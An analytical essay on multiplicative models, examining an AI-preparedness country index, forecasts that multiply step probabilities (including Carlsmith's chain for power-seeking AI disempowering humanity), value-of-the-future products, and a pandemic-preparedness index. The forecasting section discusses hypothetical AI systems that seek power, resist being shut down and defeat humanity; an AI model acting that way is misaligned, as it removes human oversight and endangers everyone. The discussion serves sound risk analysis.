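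Leave-one-out testing is a weaker check than it sounds. Removing one of 144 countries hardly changes a regression line with two coefficients, so the held-out error is almost the same as the ordinary error. The countries are also not independent. When Denmark is left out, the model is still fitted to similar countries such as Sweden and Norway. *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation* (2024) explains that when the omitted case resembles those that remain, the test understates the error of overfitted models, and it recommends leaving out the neighbours too. This matters little for the simple regression above, but more for those with five or six variables. Similarity between countries could also make the interval of 0.068 to 0.097 too narrow.

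The test also cannot correct for choices the modeller made before running it. An earlier version of the ECP, which Shin includes for comparison, has a held-out error of 0.842, worse than human capital alone. He says he chose no formula for its fit to GDP. But output data for all 144 countries were available when he revised the measure, so only new data could show how well the revised formula predicts cases that could not have influenced it.

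### Twenty-seven versions of the formula

A multiverse analysis recomputes a result under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* proposed the method and used a study of fertility and women's political and religious attitudes to show that analysing a single version of the data can mislead. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) give an example with three ways to measure a variable, two ways to clean the data, three models and two estimation methods, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 analyses. They add that each combination has to be defensible as a whole, because two reasonable choices may not make sense together.

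Shin raised H, A and C to the powers 0.75, 1 and 1.25 in every combination, which gives 27 versions. The typical country's best and worst ranks were six places apart. The gap was 12 places or fewer for nine countries in ten, and the largest was 19.

The rankings are stable, but largely because population dominates them. India has more than 10,000 times as many people as the Seychelles, while the AI term can't even double a country's score. None of the 27 versions changes the exponent on population, and removing the AI term gives a ranking that correlates at 0.996 with the original. The stability therefore shows that the choice of exponents makes little difference to the ranks, but it doesn't show that the chosen exponents are right.

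For the same reason, little of the ECP's effect on the ranking comes from AI. The ECP moves 89 countries at least ten places from their rank by population. Singapore, for example, rises from 97th to 56th and Chad falls from 56th to 98th. But adjusting population for human capital alone already moves 76 of those 89 that far. Adding the AI term moves the typical country by two places.

### The direct test of multiplication

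Shin tested whether opportunity and governance reinforce each other by regressing the logarithm of output per person on capital per person, human capital, A and C, and then adding A × C. Taking logarithms would turn a pure product into a sum, but the 1 in the bracket prevents this. If the ECP's formula described cause and effect, the coefficient on A × C should still be positive.

The interaction coefficient was −1.075, with a p-value of 0.371, so the estimate is easily compatible with no interaction. Taken literally, it would mean that opportunity matters less in well-governed countries. A rise of 0.1 in A would go with about 10 per cent more output per person where governance is 0.3, but about 5 per cent more where it is 0.8.

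That regression also included population. Without population, the coefficient was −1.034, and adding A × C raised the held-out error from 0.3137 to 0.3160. A rise of less than 1 per cent is what one would expect from adding an uninformative variable.

This result does not refute the formula either. For a country with average scores, the formula implies an interaction of about 0.65, or 0.35 after allowing for the exponent of 0.54 that Shin finds for human capital and AI together, holding capital constant. The 95 per cent interval around his estimate of the interaction runs from about −3.4 to 1.3, which includes both 0.35 and zero. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of 0.35 would require roughly 13,000 countries like these, so this regression cannot settle the question with any cross-section of countries.

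The same regressions show how much the AI term's contribution depends on the other variables in the model. In the simple comparison, the term cut the held-out error by 11 per cent. Once capital per person and human capital are included, A and C together cut it by only 2 per cent, from 0.3207 to 0.3137. This figure depends on the order of entry, because human capital enters first and is credited with any explanatory power it shares with the AI scores. When Shin averages over both orders, human capital and the AI variables contribute about equally to explaining the variation that capital per person leaves unexplained.

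### Letting the data choose the exponents

The ECP gives the same exponent to population, to human capital and to the AI term as a whole. Shin tested this by estimating the three separately:

| Factor | Estimated exponent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Population, N | 0.946 | 0.025 |
| Human capital, H | 1.562 | 0.178 |
| AI term, 1 + A × C | 1.598 | 0.679 |

The data reject the hypothesis that all three exponents are equal. They also reject equal exponents on population and human capital (p = 0.0003), and an exponent of exactly 1 on population (p = 0.03). A country with 10 per cent more human capital per person has about 16 per cent more output. The difference in output may exceed 10 per cent because such countries also have more machinery and better infrastructure, which this regression omits.

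The test does not reject equal exponents on human capital and the AI term (p = 0.97). This equality is the only restriction that the ECP adds to older measures, and Shin rightly says that failing to reject it is weaker than evidence for it. With a standard error of 0.679, the AI exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.9. The data would therefore also fail to reject an AI exponent half as large as the one on human capital.

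Estimating the exponents instead of fixing them lowers the held-out error from 0.641 to 0.507, a bigger improvement than adding the AI term. Shin still keeps them fixed, because estimated exponents would change with the sample and the year, and because an index whose weights come from GDP can't be used to interpret GDP. That is a good reason to fix the weights in a scoring rule, but it would cast doubt on the weights in a causal model.

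### Why the fit improves anyway

Total output is population times output per person, so any variable that is higher in rich countries will help to predict it, whether or not that variable has anything to do with AI. The AI term, A × C, rises with income, averaging 0.095 in low-income countries, 0.135 in lower-middle-income countries, 0.220 in upper-middle-income countries and 0.454 in high-income countries. Its rank correlation with income group is 0.849, which agrees with Brik's finding that readiness indices follow national wealth.

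If the term improves the fit because it stands in for income, formulas that favour rich countries more strongly should fit better, even if they don't multiply A by C. Shin's alternative versions allow a rough check. The middle column below is calculated from his group averages and assumes that A and C are equal in the fifth and sixth rows.

| AI term | Advantage it gives high-income over low-income countries | Held-out error |
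|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.723 |
| 1 + 0.25 × A × C | 9% | 0.697 |
| 1 + 0.5 × A × C | 17% | 0.675 |
| 1 + 0.75 × A × C | 25% | 0.656 |
| 1 + average of A and C | about 28% | 0.649 |
| 1 + square root of A × C | about 28% | 0.649 |
| 1 + A × C (the ECP) | 33% | 0.641 |

The error falls steadily as the advantage grows. The version that averages A and C achieves nine-tenths of the ECP's improvement without any multiplication. The square-root version multiplies them and gives no bonus if either is zero, but it fits no better than the averaged version. The fit seems to depend on how far the term separates rich countries from poor ones, and the plain product separates them most.

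Shin replies that A × C still varies within income groups. Among high-income countries, for example, the value at the 90th percentile is 2.4 times the value at the 10th. This variation shows that A × C contains more information than the four income-group labels, but not that it contains more than income itself, because income also varies widely within a group that includes both Uruguay and Luxembourg.

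Some of the overlap is built into the measures. The IMF measures the cost of internet access as a share of average income. If a connection costs $20 a month in two countries, it takes 2 per cent of income where people earn $1,000 a month and 20 per cent where they earn $100, so the richer country scores better even though the price is the same. Human capital is also tied to output, because the World Bank chose its weights to reflect earnings and equates 10 more points with about 10 per cent more GDP per person in the long run. Causation also runs from GDP to preparedness, because rich countries can afford better schools, networks and regulators. Shin acknowledges both problems and treats the fit to GDP as a sign of coherence, not as proof that AI preparedness has an effect of its own.

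### Whether output in 2024 could show an effect of AI

AI preparedness, however well measured, could not have had much effect on output by 2024. Chatbots based on large language models had been widely available for only about two years. The highest of the productivity estimates described earlier, by Tamkin and McCrory, is 1.8 percentage points a year, and it assumes that everyone adopts the technology. If high-income countries had gained that much for two years and low-income countries had gained nothing, output in high-income countries would be less than 4 per cent higher as a result. The ECP's AI term gives high-income countries an advantage of 33 per cent, so nearly all of what it captures in the 2024 data must be something other than AI.

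An effect of 4 per cent would also be too small to detect among the other differences between countries. According to the World Bank, output per hour in the ten most productive countries in 2023 was more than 30 times that in the ten least productive.

An analyst could check this by running the same comparison with output from 2010, before any of the AI systems in question existed. Shin does not report this check. If the AI term improved the fit just as much, the improvement in 2024 could not be evidence of an effect of AI. Actual use of AI would be a better outcome than GDP, and Shin mentions a 2026 IMF working paper by Fan and Nguyen that estimates AI use across countries from usage data.

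### The defence as a planning rule

Shin calls the product of opportunity and governance "a planning rule rather than causal complementarity". The ECP is therefore a scoring rule, not a claim that the two multiply in the world. It is meant to stop excellent infrastructure from fully making up for weak governance, or the reverse. If two countries have equal populations and human capital, one that scores 0.5 on both opportunity and governance has an ECP 8 per cent higher than one that scores 0.8 on opportunity and 0.2 on governance.

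He also answers Ravallion's demand that index designers state their trade-offs, which anyone can work out from the formula. He recommends publishing H, A and C beside the total, with results for several sizes of AI bonus. In the invented country above, raising governance from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the ECP as much as adding 3.8 points of human capital. If the AI bonus were a quarter as large, the same improvement would be equal to only 1.2 points. A finance ministry choosing between schools and regulators would therefore get a different answer from each version, and the choice of version is a convention. The country's rank might barely move in either case, so stable rankings would not reveal this problem.

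Shin says which findings would count against the measure:

- If independent data on adoption and productivity show that regulation and ethics are not a bottleneck, C needs replacing or the multiplication has to go.
- If data that follow adoption, organisational change and productivity over time persistently show no complementarity between opportunity and governance, an additive formula or a different kind of bottleneck should take its place.
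- If the conversion from human capital scores to productivity doesn't hold across countries, H needs recalibrating.

A pure scoring rule would not have to pass these tests, because they test a causal model. By accepting that evidence could overturn his rule, Shin concedes that it depends on a belief about how AI produces benefits, which his own data neither support nor rule out. He doesn't say how small the interaction would have to be, or how precisely measured, before he would give up multiplying. Without such a limit, studies as imprecise as this one could keep failing to detect an interaction without ever refuting the rule. The interaction of 0.35 implied by his formula would be a reasonable benchmark, at least for studies with the same variables. A study whose interval for the interaction lay entirely below 0.35 would count against multiplying.

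## Multiplying uncertain judgements in forecasts

Countries' governance and human capital scores are already available to multiply, but there is no data on how often AI systems take power from humanity, because it has never happened. Forecasters usually estimate the probability of such an event by breaking it into steps, judging how likely each step is, and multiplying those probabilities. Philosophers have also multiplied judgements about how good a future society would be in different respects.

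### Conditional probabilities and unconditional guesses

Each probability in a chain has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the steps' overall probabilities instead can give a badly wrong result, even if each one is correct.

Suppose a disaster requires six safeguards to fail. A forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the world is fragile, in which case each safeguard has a 90 per cent chance of failing, and an even chance that it is robust, in which case each has a 30 per cent chance. Taken alone, each failure has a probability of 60 per cent, and six of those multiply to 4.7 per cent. But the real probability of disaster is

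0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.3^6 = 26.6 per cent

Each failure is evidence that the world is fragile, so it should raise the probability of the next failure. The correct conditional probabilities are 60, 75, 84, 88, 89 and 90 per cent, which multiply to 26.6 per cent. A forecaster who updates too little might write 60, 65, 70, 75, 75 and 75 per cent, which multiply to 12 per cent. All six of these numbers look reasonable, and multiplying them would not reveal the mistake.

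### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, persuasion or military strategy), make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith wrote before the release of ChatGPT, so his estimate is now mainly useful as an example of the method.

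| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
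| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the premises. Small changes to them could produce that increase. If the first five probabilities were 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, the product would be 10.4 per cent.

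Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the premises and got overall probabilities from about 1 to 40 per cent. If all six premises were equally probable, each would need a probability of 46 per cent to give an overall probability of 1 per cent, 61 per cent to give 5 per cent, and 86 per cent to give 40 per cent. Few people could say with confidence which of these three values is right for a question about AI in 2070. Carlsmith admits that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

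He named three problems with such arguments himself. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so fail to update on them. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the overall probability. And the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. He accepts that the third problem applies to his estimate, which is therefore a lower bound. He says he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

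To check the second problem, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which gives 4.6 per cent. The 35 per cent replaces his premises about incentives and safety, which multiply to 32 per cent. The extra three points presumably cover cases where someone builds dangerous systems without a strong incentive, which the longer chain leaves out. The agreement between the two totals is weak evidence, because he had already settled on about 5 per cent and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

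### The "multiple stage fallacy"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple stage fallacy". In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gives less than 2 per cent overall. Trump's win does not by itself refute that estimate, but using 50 per cent for every stage was a mistake. A candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than people thought, so 50 per cent is too low for the fourth.

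Yudkowsky gives three causes for the fallacy: people update too little after each stage, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and prefer middling probabilities. As a result, a long enough list of stages can make anything seem improbable. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes these causes in a reply to a more recent estimate. Carlsmith had listed much the same three problems, so the dispute is about how much they distort a particular estimate.

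Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thinks they distort Carlsmith's estimate a great deal. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but called that number much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe requires all six conditions, and Soares's as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe.

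A preference for middling probabilities biases the two kinds of model in opposite directions. If a forecaster gives each of five events a 60 per cent chance, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent when catastrophe requires all five, and 92 per cent when survival does. Harms gives a similar example in which humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in every year for a century. A forecaster who knows nothing about the year 2093 might think 99 per cent a reasonable guess for the chance of surviving it. The same guess for every year gives a 63 per cent chance of extinction.

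In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defends splitting a claim into steps because leaving it whole can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold. People who commit the conjunction fallacy judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, although a story can't be more probable than any of its parts. So the arithmetic of a probability chain is sound, and any fault must be in the probabilities or in the list of steps.

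The estimate that Harms criticises shows how hard it is to settle whether a forecast has such faults. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, a 30 per cent chance that better methods fail too, a 40 per cent chance that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and an 80 per cent chance that they can then defeat humanity. These multiply to 2.6 per cent. He says he explicitly conditioned each step on the ones before it.

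Harms replies that saying so isn't enough, because the blogger also defended his numbers by pointing to general uncertainty about each step. In the example of the six safeguards, the later steps should be *less* uncertain than the first. The chain also leaves out people deliberately misusing AI, to which the blogger separately gives 8 per cent, three times the chain's product. Harms is right that saying you have updated is different from updating, but to show that the blogger's numbers are too low he has to argue about each step, as he goes on to do.

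Some evidence suggests that general attitudes influence people's estimates for every step. About ten people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities, and 13 of the 15 correlations between their estimates for different steps were positive. Reviewers who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about the others. This doesn't prove that they updated too little, since a consistent pessimist can condition correctly. The sample is also too small for reliable correlations.

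### Mixing the answers of different forecasters

In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund ran an essay contest on AI risk. One entrant, a health economist, argued that most forecasters had overestimated the risk of an out-of-control AI because they ignored the uncertainty in each step. The economist asked 42 readers of online forums to estimate probabilities for steps similar to Carlsmith's, but without the 2070 deadline. The risk calculated from their answers, ignoring uncertainty, was 18.7 per cent.

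The economist then had a computer pick one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, and multiply the answers. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the products were below 3 per cent and about one in twenty was 50 per cent or higher. The essay's headline figure for the risk was 1.6 per cent. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations even though average estimates predict many.

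Low answers have such a large effect because no answer can exceed 100 per cent, so high answers cannot cancel them. Five answers of 80 per cent and one of 5 per cent multiply to 1.6 per cent. Raising one of the 80s to 100 per cent increases this only to 2 per cent.

The figure of 1.6 per cent also depends on an unusual average, the geometric mean of the odds. The ordinary mean of the same products was about 9.6 per cent. The ordinary mean is the right one here because the economist described the products as possible worlds that we might live in. Statisticians have reasons to use the geometric mean when they combine several experts' opinions about one event, which is a different task. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 60 per cent. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 + 6 = 6.9 per cent. The geometric mean of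 the odds gives 1.6 per cent, and an insurer who used that figure would charge too little to cover its expected losses.

Critics objected that the method makes the multiple stage fallacy worse. If some respondents prefer middling answers or forget to condition, their numbers pull down many of the products. Mixing answers from different people then removes the remaining correlation. If half the respondents answered 90 per cent to all six questions and the other half 30 per cent, the average of their individual estimates would be 26.6 per cent, but the average after mixing would be 4.7 per cent.

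When the economist multiplied each survey respondent's own six answers, the ordinary mean was 17.3 per cent instead of 9.6. Mixing answers from different respondents therefore appears to have nearly halved the estimate, although missing answers may account for some of the difference. The economist called correlated answers a serious weakness of the method but thought the conclusions would hold despite this. It remains true that a single average hides large differences between plausible levels of risk, but the claim that forecasters had overestimated the risk almost tenfold does not hold.

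### How uncertainty grows

Suppose each factor in a product is uncertain by a factor of 3, meaning that the true value probably lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. In logarithms, each estimate has a margin of error of log 3. The errors in a sum of logarithms add, and if they are independent, their variances add too. The margin for n factors is therefore √n × log 3, and the product is uncertain by a factor of

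3^√n

For six factors this is 3^2.45, or about 15. If all six estimates are too high or too low together, the product is uncertain by 3^6 = 729. In between, when every pair of errors has the correlation ρ, the factor is

3^√(n + n × (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between the errors | Uncertainty of a product of six factors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 times too high or too low |
| 0.1 | 27 times |
| 0.25 | 57 times |
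| 0.5 | 154 times |
| 1 | 729 times |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which an analyst would struggle to detect, nearly doubles the uncertainty. Exponents also change the uncertainty. If a term is uncertain by a factor of 3, squaring it raises that to a factor of 9, and taking its square root reduces it to 1.7.

Many ranges are published without stating how errors in the inputs are correlated. Aghion and Bunel's range runs from the result with every input at its lowest to the result with every input at its highest. Those extremes would be likely only if the errors were almost perfectly correlated. If the errors were independent, the same inputs would give a narrower range.

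Probabilities need more care because they can't exceed 100 per cent. A judgement of 65 per cent can be three times too high but not three times too low. In a chain like Carlsmith's, revising the premises with low probabilities can raise the total most.

Correlation also changes the average of the product. For two factors,

average of (A × G) = average of A × average of G + covariance of A and G

The covariance is positive when A and G tend to be high together. If both average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the average product is 0.27 instead of 0.25.

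The effect can be far larger with more factors. Suppose six factors follow lognormal distributions (bell curves in logarithms), and the factor of 3 covers 90 per cent of the possible values. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair nearly doubles the average product, and a correlation of 0.3 makes it about seven times as large. The median stays the same, because the increase comes from rare cases in which every factor is high. Multiplying six best guesses therefore gives a figure well below the average outcome, even if each guess is the correct average for its factor.

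### The value of the future as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, multiply judgements of a different kind. They ask how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives but makes no serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. On their scale, extinction has a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as an even gamble between the two. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and argue that few futures meet that threshold.

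Their main reason is that a rich, free and peaceful society could still make a single moral mistake that loses most of the possible value, perhaps without noticing. It might own vast numbers of conscious digital beings as property. It might fill the galaxy with blissful beings who have no autonomy, which would be a mistake if autonomy matters. Or it might stay small when a larger population would be much better. They claim that many societies would get something important wrong whichever moral view is right, but they don't claim to know which one is.

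To capture this idea, they suggest treating value as the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Their results match a model with five factors, in which the average future has a value of about 0.03 and a future better than 75 per cent of the others has a value of 0.034. A future better than 99.9 per cent of the others, which they treat as the best feasible, has a value of 0.48. A future can therefore do fairly well on average across the factors and still achieve a small fraction of the possible value.

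A simpler illustration scores ten factors at 0.9 each, for a product of 0.35. This result can be interpreted in two ways. If every factor is certain to reach nine-tenths of its ideal level, the future will have a value of 0.35 and cannot be mostly great. If each factor has a 90 per cent chance of going perfectly and any failure reduces the value to zero, there is a 35 per cent chance of a perfect future. Only the second interpretation is a probability chain, and it makes a mostly great future much more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model is closer to the first, because its factors are amounts of value.

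The result depends heavily on the number of factors. The table shows the result for different numbers of factors, and for five factors that are always equal.

| Factors | Average value | Best feasible value | Share of futures at least half as good as the best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 5, perfectly correlated | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |

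Nobody has a complete list of the factors, and one person may split a factor that another treats as one. If a society scores 0.9 on wellbeing, splitting wellbeing into physical and mental health should not change its contribution to the total, so the two parts would have to score about 0.95 each. Giving both parts 0.9, or drawing both from the same range as before, lowers the estimated value of the future just because someone described it in more detail. Like the multiple stage fallacy, this makes an outcome look worse by adding items to a list.

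Correlation between the factors matters almost as much. A society that thinks carefully about digital beings will probably also think carefully about population size, while one whose rulers care only about themselves may get both wrong. With perfect correlation, mostly great futures are nearly nine times as common as with independent factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill partly avoid this objection by setting aside futures in which people make a serious effort to achieve the best, which would improve many factors at once. But wealth, political institutions and education could still affect several factors.

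A single flaw can also ruin the future in a model that doesn't multiply factors. If the value of the future were the *lowest* of five independent factors, one bad factor would still lose most of the value, but about 10 per cent of futures would be mostly great, compared with 1.5 per cent when the factors are multiplied. Multiplying factors between 0 and 1 also rules out futures worse than extinction, which Moorhouse and MacAskill elsewhere allow for. If factors could go below zero, two negative factors would multiply to a good future.

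Outcome data can't test the product, because it is a claim about how to value futures. People can still check whether they accept its implications. For example, it implies that halving diversity halves the value of a future, whether its inhabitants are ecstatic or barely content. Someone who thinks the absolute loss would be about the same in both cases has a reason to add the two factors instead of multiplying them.

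Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for their conclusion without the toy model, so rejecting the model would not refute it. We could only ever affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well, a civilisation confined to the Milky Way could therefore achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The toy model helps to explain their view, but its percentages shouldn't influence anyone's estimate of how good the future will be.

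### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

The formula for uncertainty suggests that splitting a forecast into factors helps when the product is less uncertain than a direct guess. If four factors have independent errors and each is uncertain by a factor of 3, their product is uncertain by a factor of 9. That is much better than a direct guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100, but worse than one that is good to within a factor of 3. If the four errors have a correlation of 0.5, the product is uncertain by a factor of 32, which is a much smaller improvement on the first guess.

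Experiments fit this pattern. In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and found that multiplying estimates of the parts improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not for six other problems. They found the same difference when they gave ten new problems to 280 people. Splitting a problem often made estimates less accurate when the answer was not extreme and uncertain.

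MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), advises people to split a problem only if they can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the whole. It warns that products are especially sensitive to correlated errors. It also recommends splitting the same problem in several ways and combining the results. Carlsmith partly did this with his shorter version, but he used largely the same concepts and already knew which answer he expected.

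These experiments mostly concerned quantities with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about probabilities of unprecedented events. A direct guess at an extreme quantity, such as a number in the billions, can be far too high or far too low, while a probability leaves less room for error. The steps leading to an AI catastrophe may also be no easier to judge than the catastrophe itself.

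Evidence on AI forecasters is also indirect. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 forecasting prompts on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most made little difference. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster starts with a probability and multiplies its odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, made the forecasts noticeably worse. This calculation is valid if each strength accounts for the evidence already used, but a forecaster who treats two reports of the same event as independent will count that event twice. The models are now old, and newer ones may handle this better. Researchers could find out by having people and current models forecast the same questions both directly and in steps, with questions that resolve within months.

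## Tests against outcomes and conditions for rejection

An analyst who already knows the outcome can usually find exponents, a scale or a cut-off date that makes a multiplicative model fit it. A failed prediction published before the event is much harder to explain away. Few multiplicative models of AI have included predictions published in advance. In public health, however, a pandemic began within months of the publication of an index of pandemic preparedness, and researchers have argued ever since about how well the index did.

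### How to set up a test

Outcome tests suit causal product models, and also scoring rules that people use to make predictions. A test has five steps:

1. Name the outcome, the date and the data source. "National benefit from AI" is too vague to turn out wrong, but "hours of work that AI saves per tax official in 2028, according to a particular survey" is precise enough.
2. Fix the exponents, the constant, the zero points and the edition of every index.
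3. Write down at least one rival formula, such as a sum, a minimum or one factor alone, and fit it to the same earlier data.
4. Find cases in which the formulas give clearly different predictions.
5. When the later data arrive, compare the formulas' errors.

(Shin's leave-one-out test for 144 countries can't replace the last step, because the output data already existed when he revised the formula.)

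Suppose an institute measures AI capability (A) and governance (G) in 2026 and sets the average country to 1 on both. It expects AI to save 100 hours per tax official in the average country in 2028. Its multiplicative formula for the hours saved is 100 × √(A × G). Three rival formulas multiply 100 by the mean of the two factors, by the lower factor, or by capability alone. All four formulas agree when the two factors are equal. The last column shows invented results for 2028.

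| | Capability | Governance | Product | Sum | Minimum | Capability alone | Hours saved in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country U | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 160 | 84 |
| Country V | 0.4 | 1.6 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 72 |
| Country W | 1.2 | 0.9 | 104 | 105 | 90 | 120 | 106 |
| Average error | | | 5 | 15 | 31 | 41 | |

The product predicts best overall because of countries U and V. In U, high capability makes up for weak governance less than the sum implies but more than the minimum allows. The sum would have been slightly more accurate if W had been the only country tested. Predicting 100 hours for every country would have given an average error of 17, so the sum is barely better than no model.

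Three countries are too few to decide between the product and the sum if the hours also vary for other reasons. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 20 hours. If the product is right, the institute would need about 8 countries like U, or about 2,700 like W, for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the sum is wrong.

The institute should also state in advance what result would make it reject the product, such as an average error in unbalanced countries that is no smaller than the sum's. It should then repeat the calculation with the 2028 scores and the original exponents, because the forecast could fail even if the formula is right, for example if governance in U improves sharply after 2026.

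### Comparison with irrelevant indicators

Another check uses the existing outcome data. The analyst builds composites from indicators unrelated to AI, such as dentists per person multiplied by the share of homes with a dishwasher, and measures how well they fit those data. Both indicators rise with national income, as AI readiness does.

Suppose a composite of capability and governance has a correlation of 0.8 with income, and the outcome has a correlation of 0.9 with income. If income is the only connection between the composite and the outcome, their correlation will be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A composite of unrelated measures, such as the numbers of dentists and dishwashers, would reach the same high correlation if it followed income equally closely.

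To do this systematically, the analyst can draw 1,000 pairs of indicators from a list fixed beforehand, then rescale and multiply them in the same way as the real factors. If 300 of the pairs fit as well as capability times governance, the good fit is not evidence for the model. If only 10 do, the real factors probably contain something that ordinary signs of wealth do not. Random numbers would be too easy to beat, because they don't correlate with income. Keeping capability and replacing only governance also tests whether governance in particular improves the fit.

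It is hard to decide which variables are irrelevant. Electricity supply and schooling also follow income, but both could affect what a country gains from AI. If the real composite does no better than the others, governance may still matter, but we can't tell from these data.

### How much of the spread each factor causes

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variation in a result among its inputs. The share for capability is

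share = variance of the average Y at each level of A ÷ total variance of Y

Let v be a factor's standard deviation divided by its mean. For Y = A × G with independent factors,

variance of Y ÷ (mean of Y)² = v_A² + v_G² + v_A² × v_G²

If v is 0.5 for capability and 0.2 for governance, the three terms are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. Capability alone causes 83 per cent of the variance, governance alone 13 per cent, and their interaction 3 per cent. The score mostly measures capability, even though both exponents are 1. A designer who wanted both factors to matter equally should reject this scoring rule, or cut capability's exponent to about 0.4 times that of governance.

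The shares are harder to interpret when the factors are correlated. Suppose log A and log G vary equally, have the same exponent and have a correlation of 0.9. Capability alone then accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in log Y, and so does governance alone, because each nearly determines the other. Once one is included, adding the other accounts for only the remaining 5 per cent. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average over the orders in which the factors can be added and give each 50 per cent. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't mean that improving governance alone would have half the effect of improving both.

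The same calculation can show which uncertain input most needs better measurement. Like a Monte Carlo simulation, it can't test the formula itself.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores countries' preparedness for pandemics on prevention, early detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment. It appeared in October 2019, after more than two years of work and at about the time COVID-19 began (Goldschmidt, 2022, *The Global Health Security Index*).

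The index adds its category scores rather than multiplying them. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports average overall scores for the 2021 edition that match a plain average of the six categories. For a country with the average scores of an advanced economy, a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, would give 57.3 instead of 57.9. With so small a difference, COVID-19 could test whether the index predicted deaths but could hardly show whether adding or multiplying the categories was better.

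After the pandemic had begun, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* hypothesised that countries with higher scores would detect their first case earlier and have fewer deaths per million. In the first half of 2020, however, the index had a weak *positive* correlation of 0.31 with deaths, and the Joint External Evaluation, another measure of preparedness, did no better at 0.37. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but this agreement was not evidence that either could predict deaths. Most published assessments found that the index had failed its first real-life test, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

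The result changed with time. In Goldschmidt's analysis of the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom, the correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. A researcher could therefore have reported a failure, no relationship or a success, depending on the date. One possible reason for the change is that the virus reached some countries months before others. Nobody had fixed the date in advance, so none of these results is the definitive test of the index.

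Researchers also disagreed about how to count deaths. Suppose one country loses 100 people per 100,000 and records 90 of those deaths, while another loses 150 and records 60. The first country appears to have done worse because it keeps better records. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, researchers measured how much this matters, comparing countries 300 days after their first reported case and allowing for income:

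| Measure of COVID-19 deaths | Difference in death rate for each 10 per cent on the index | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for incomplete data | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
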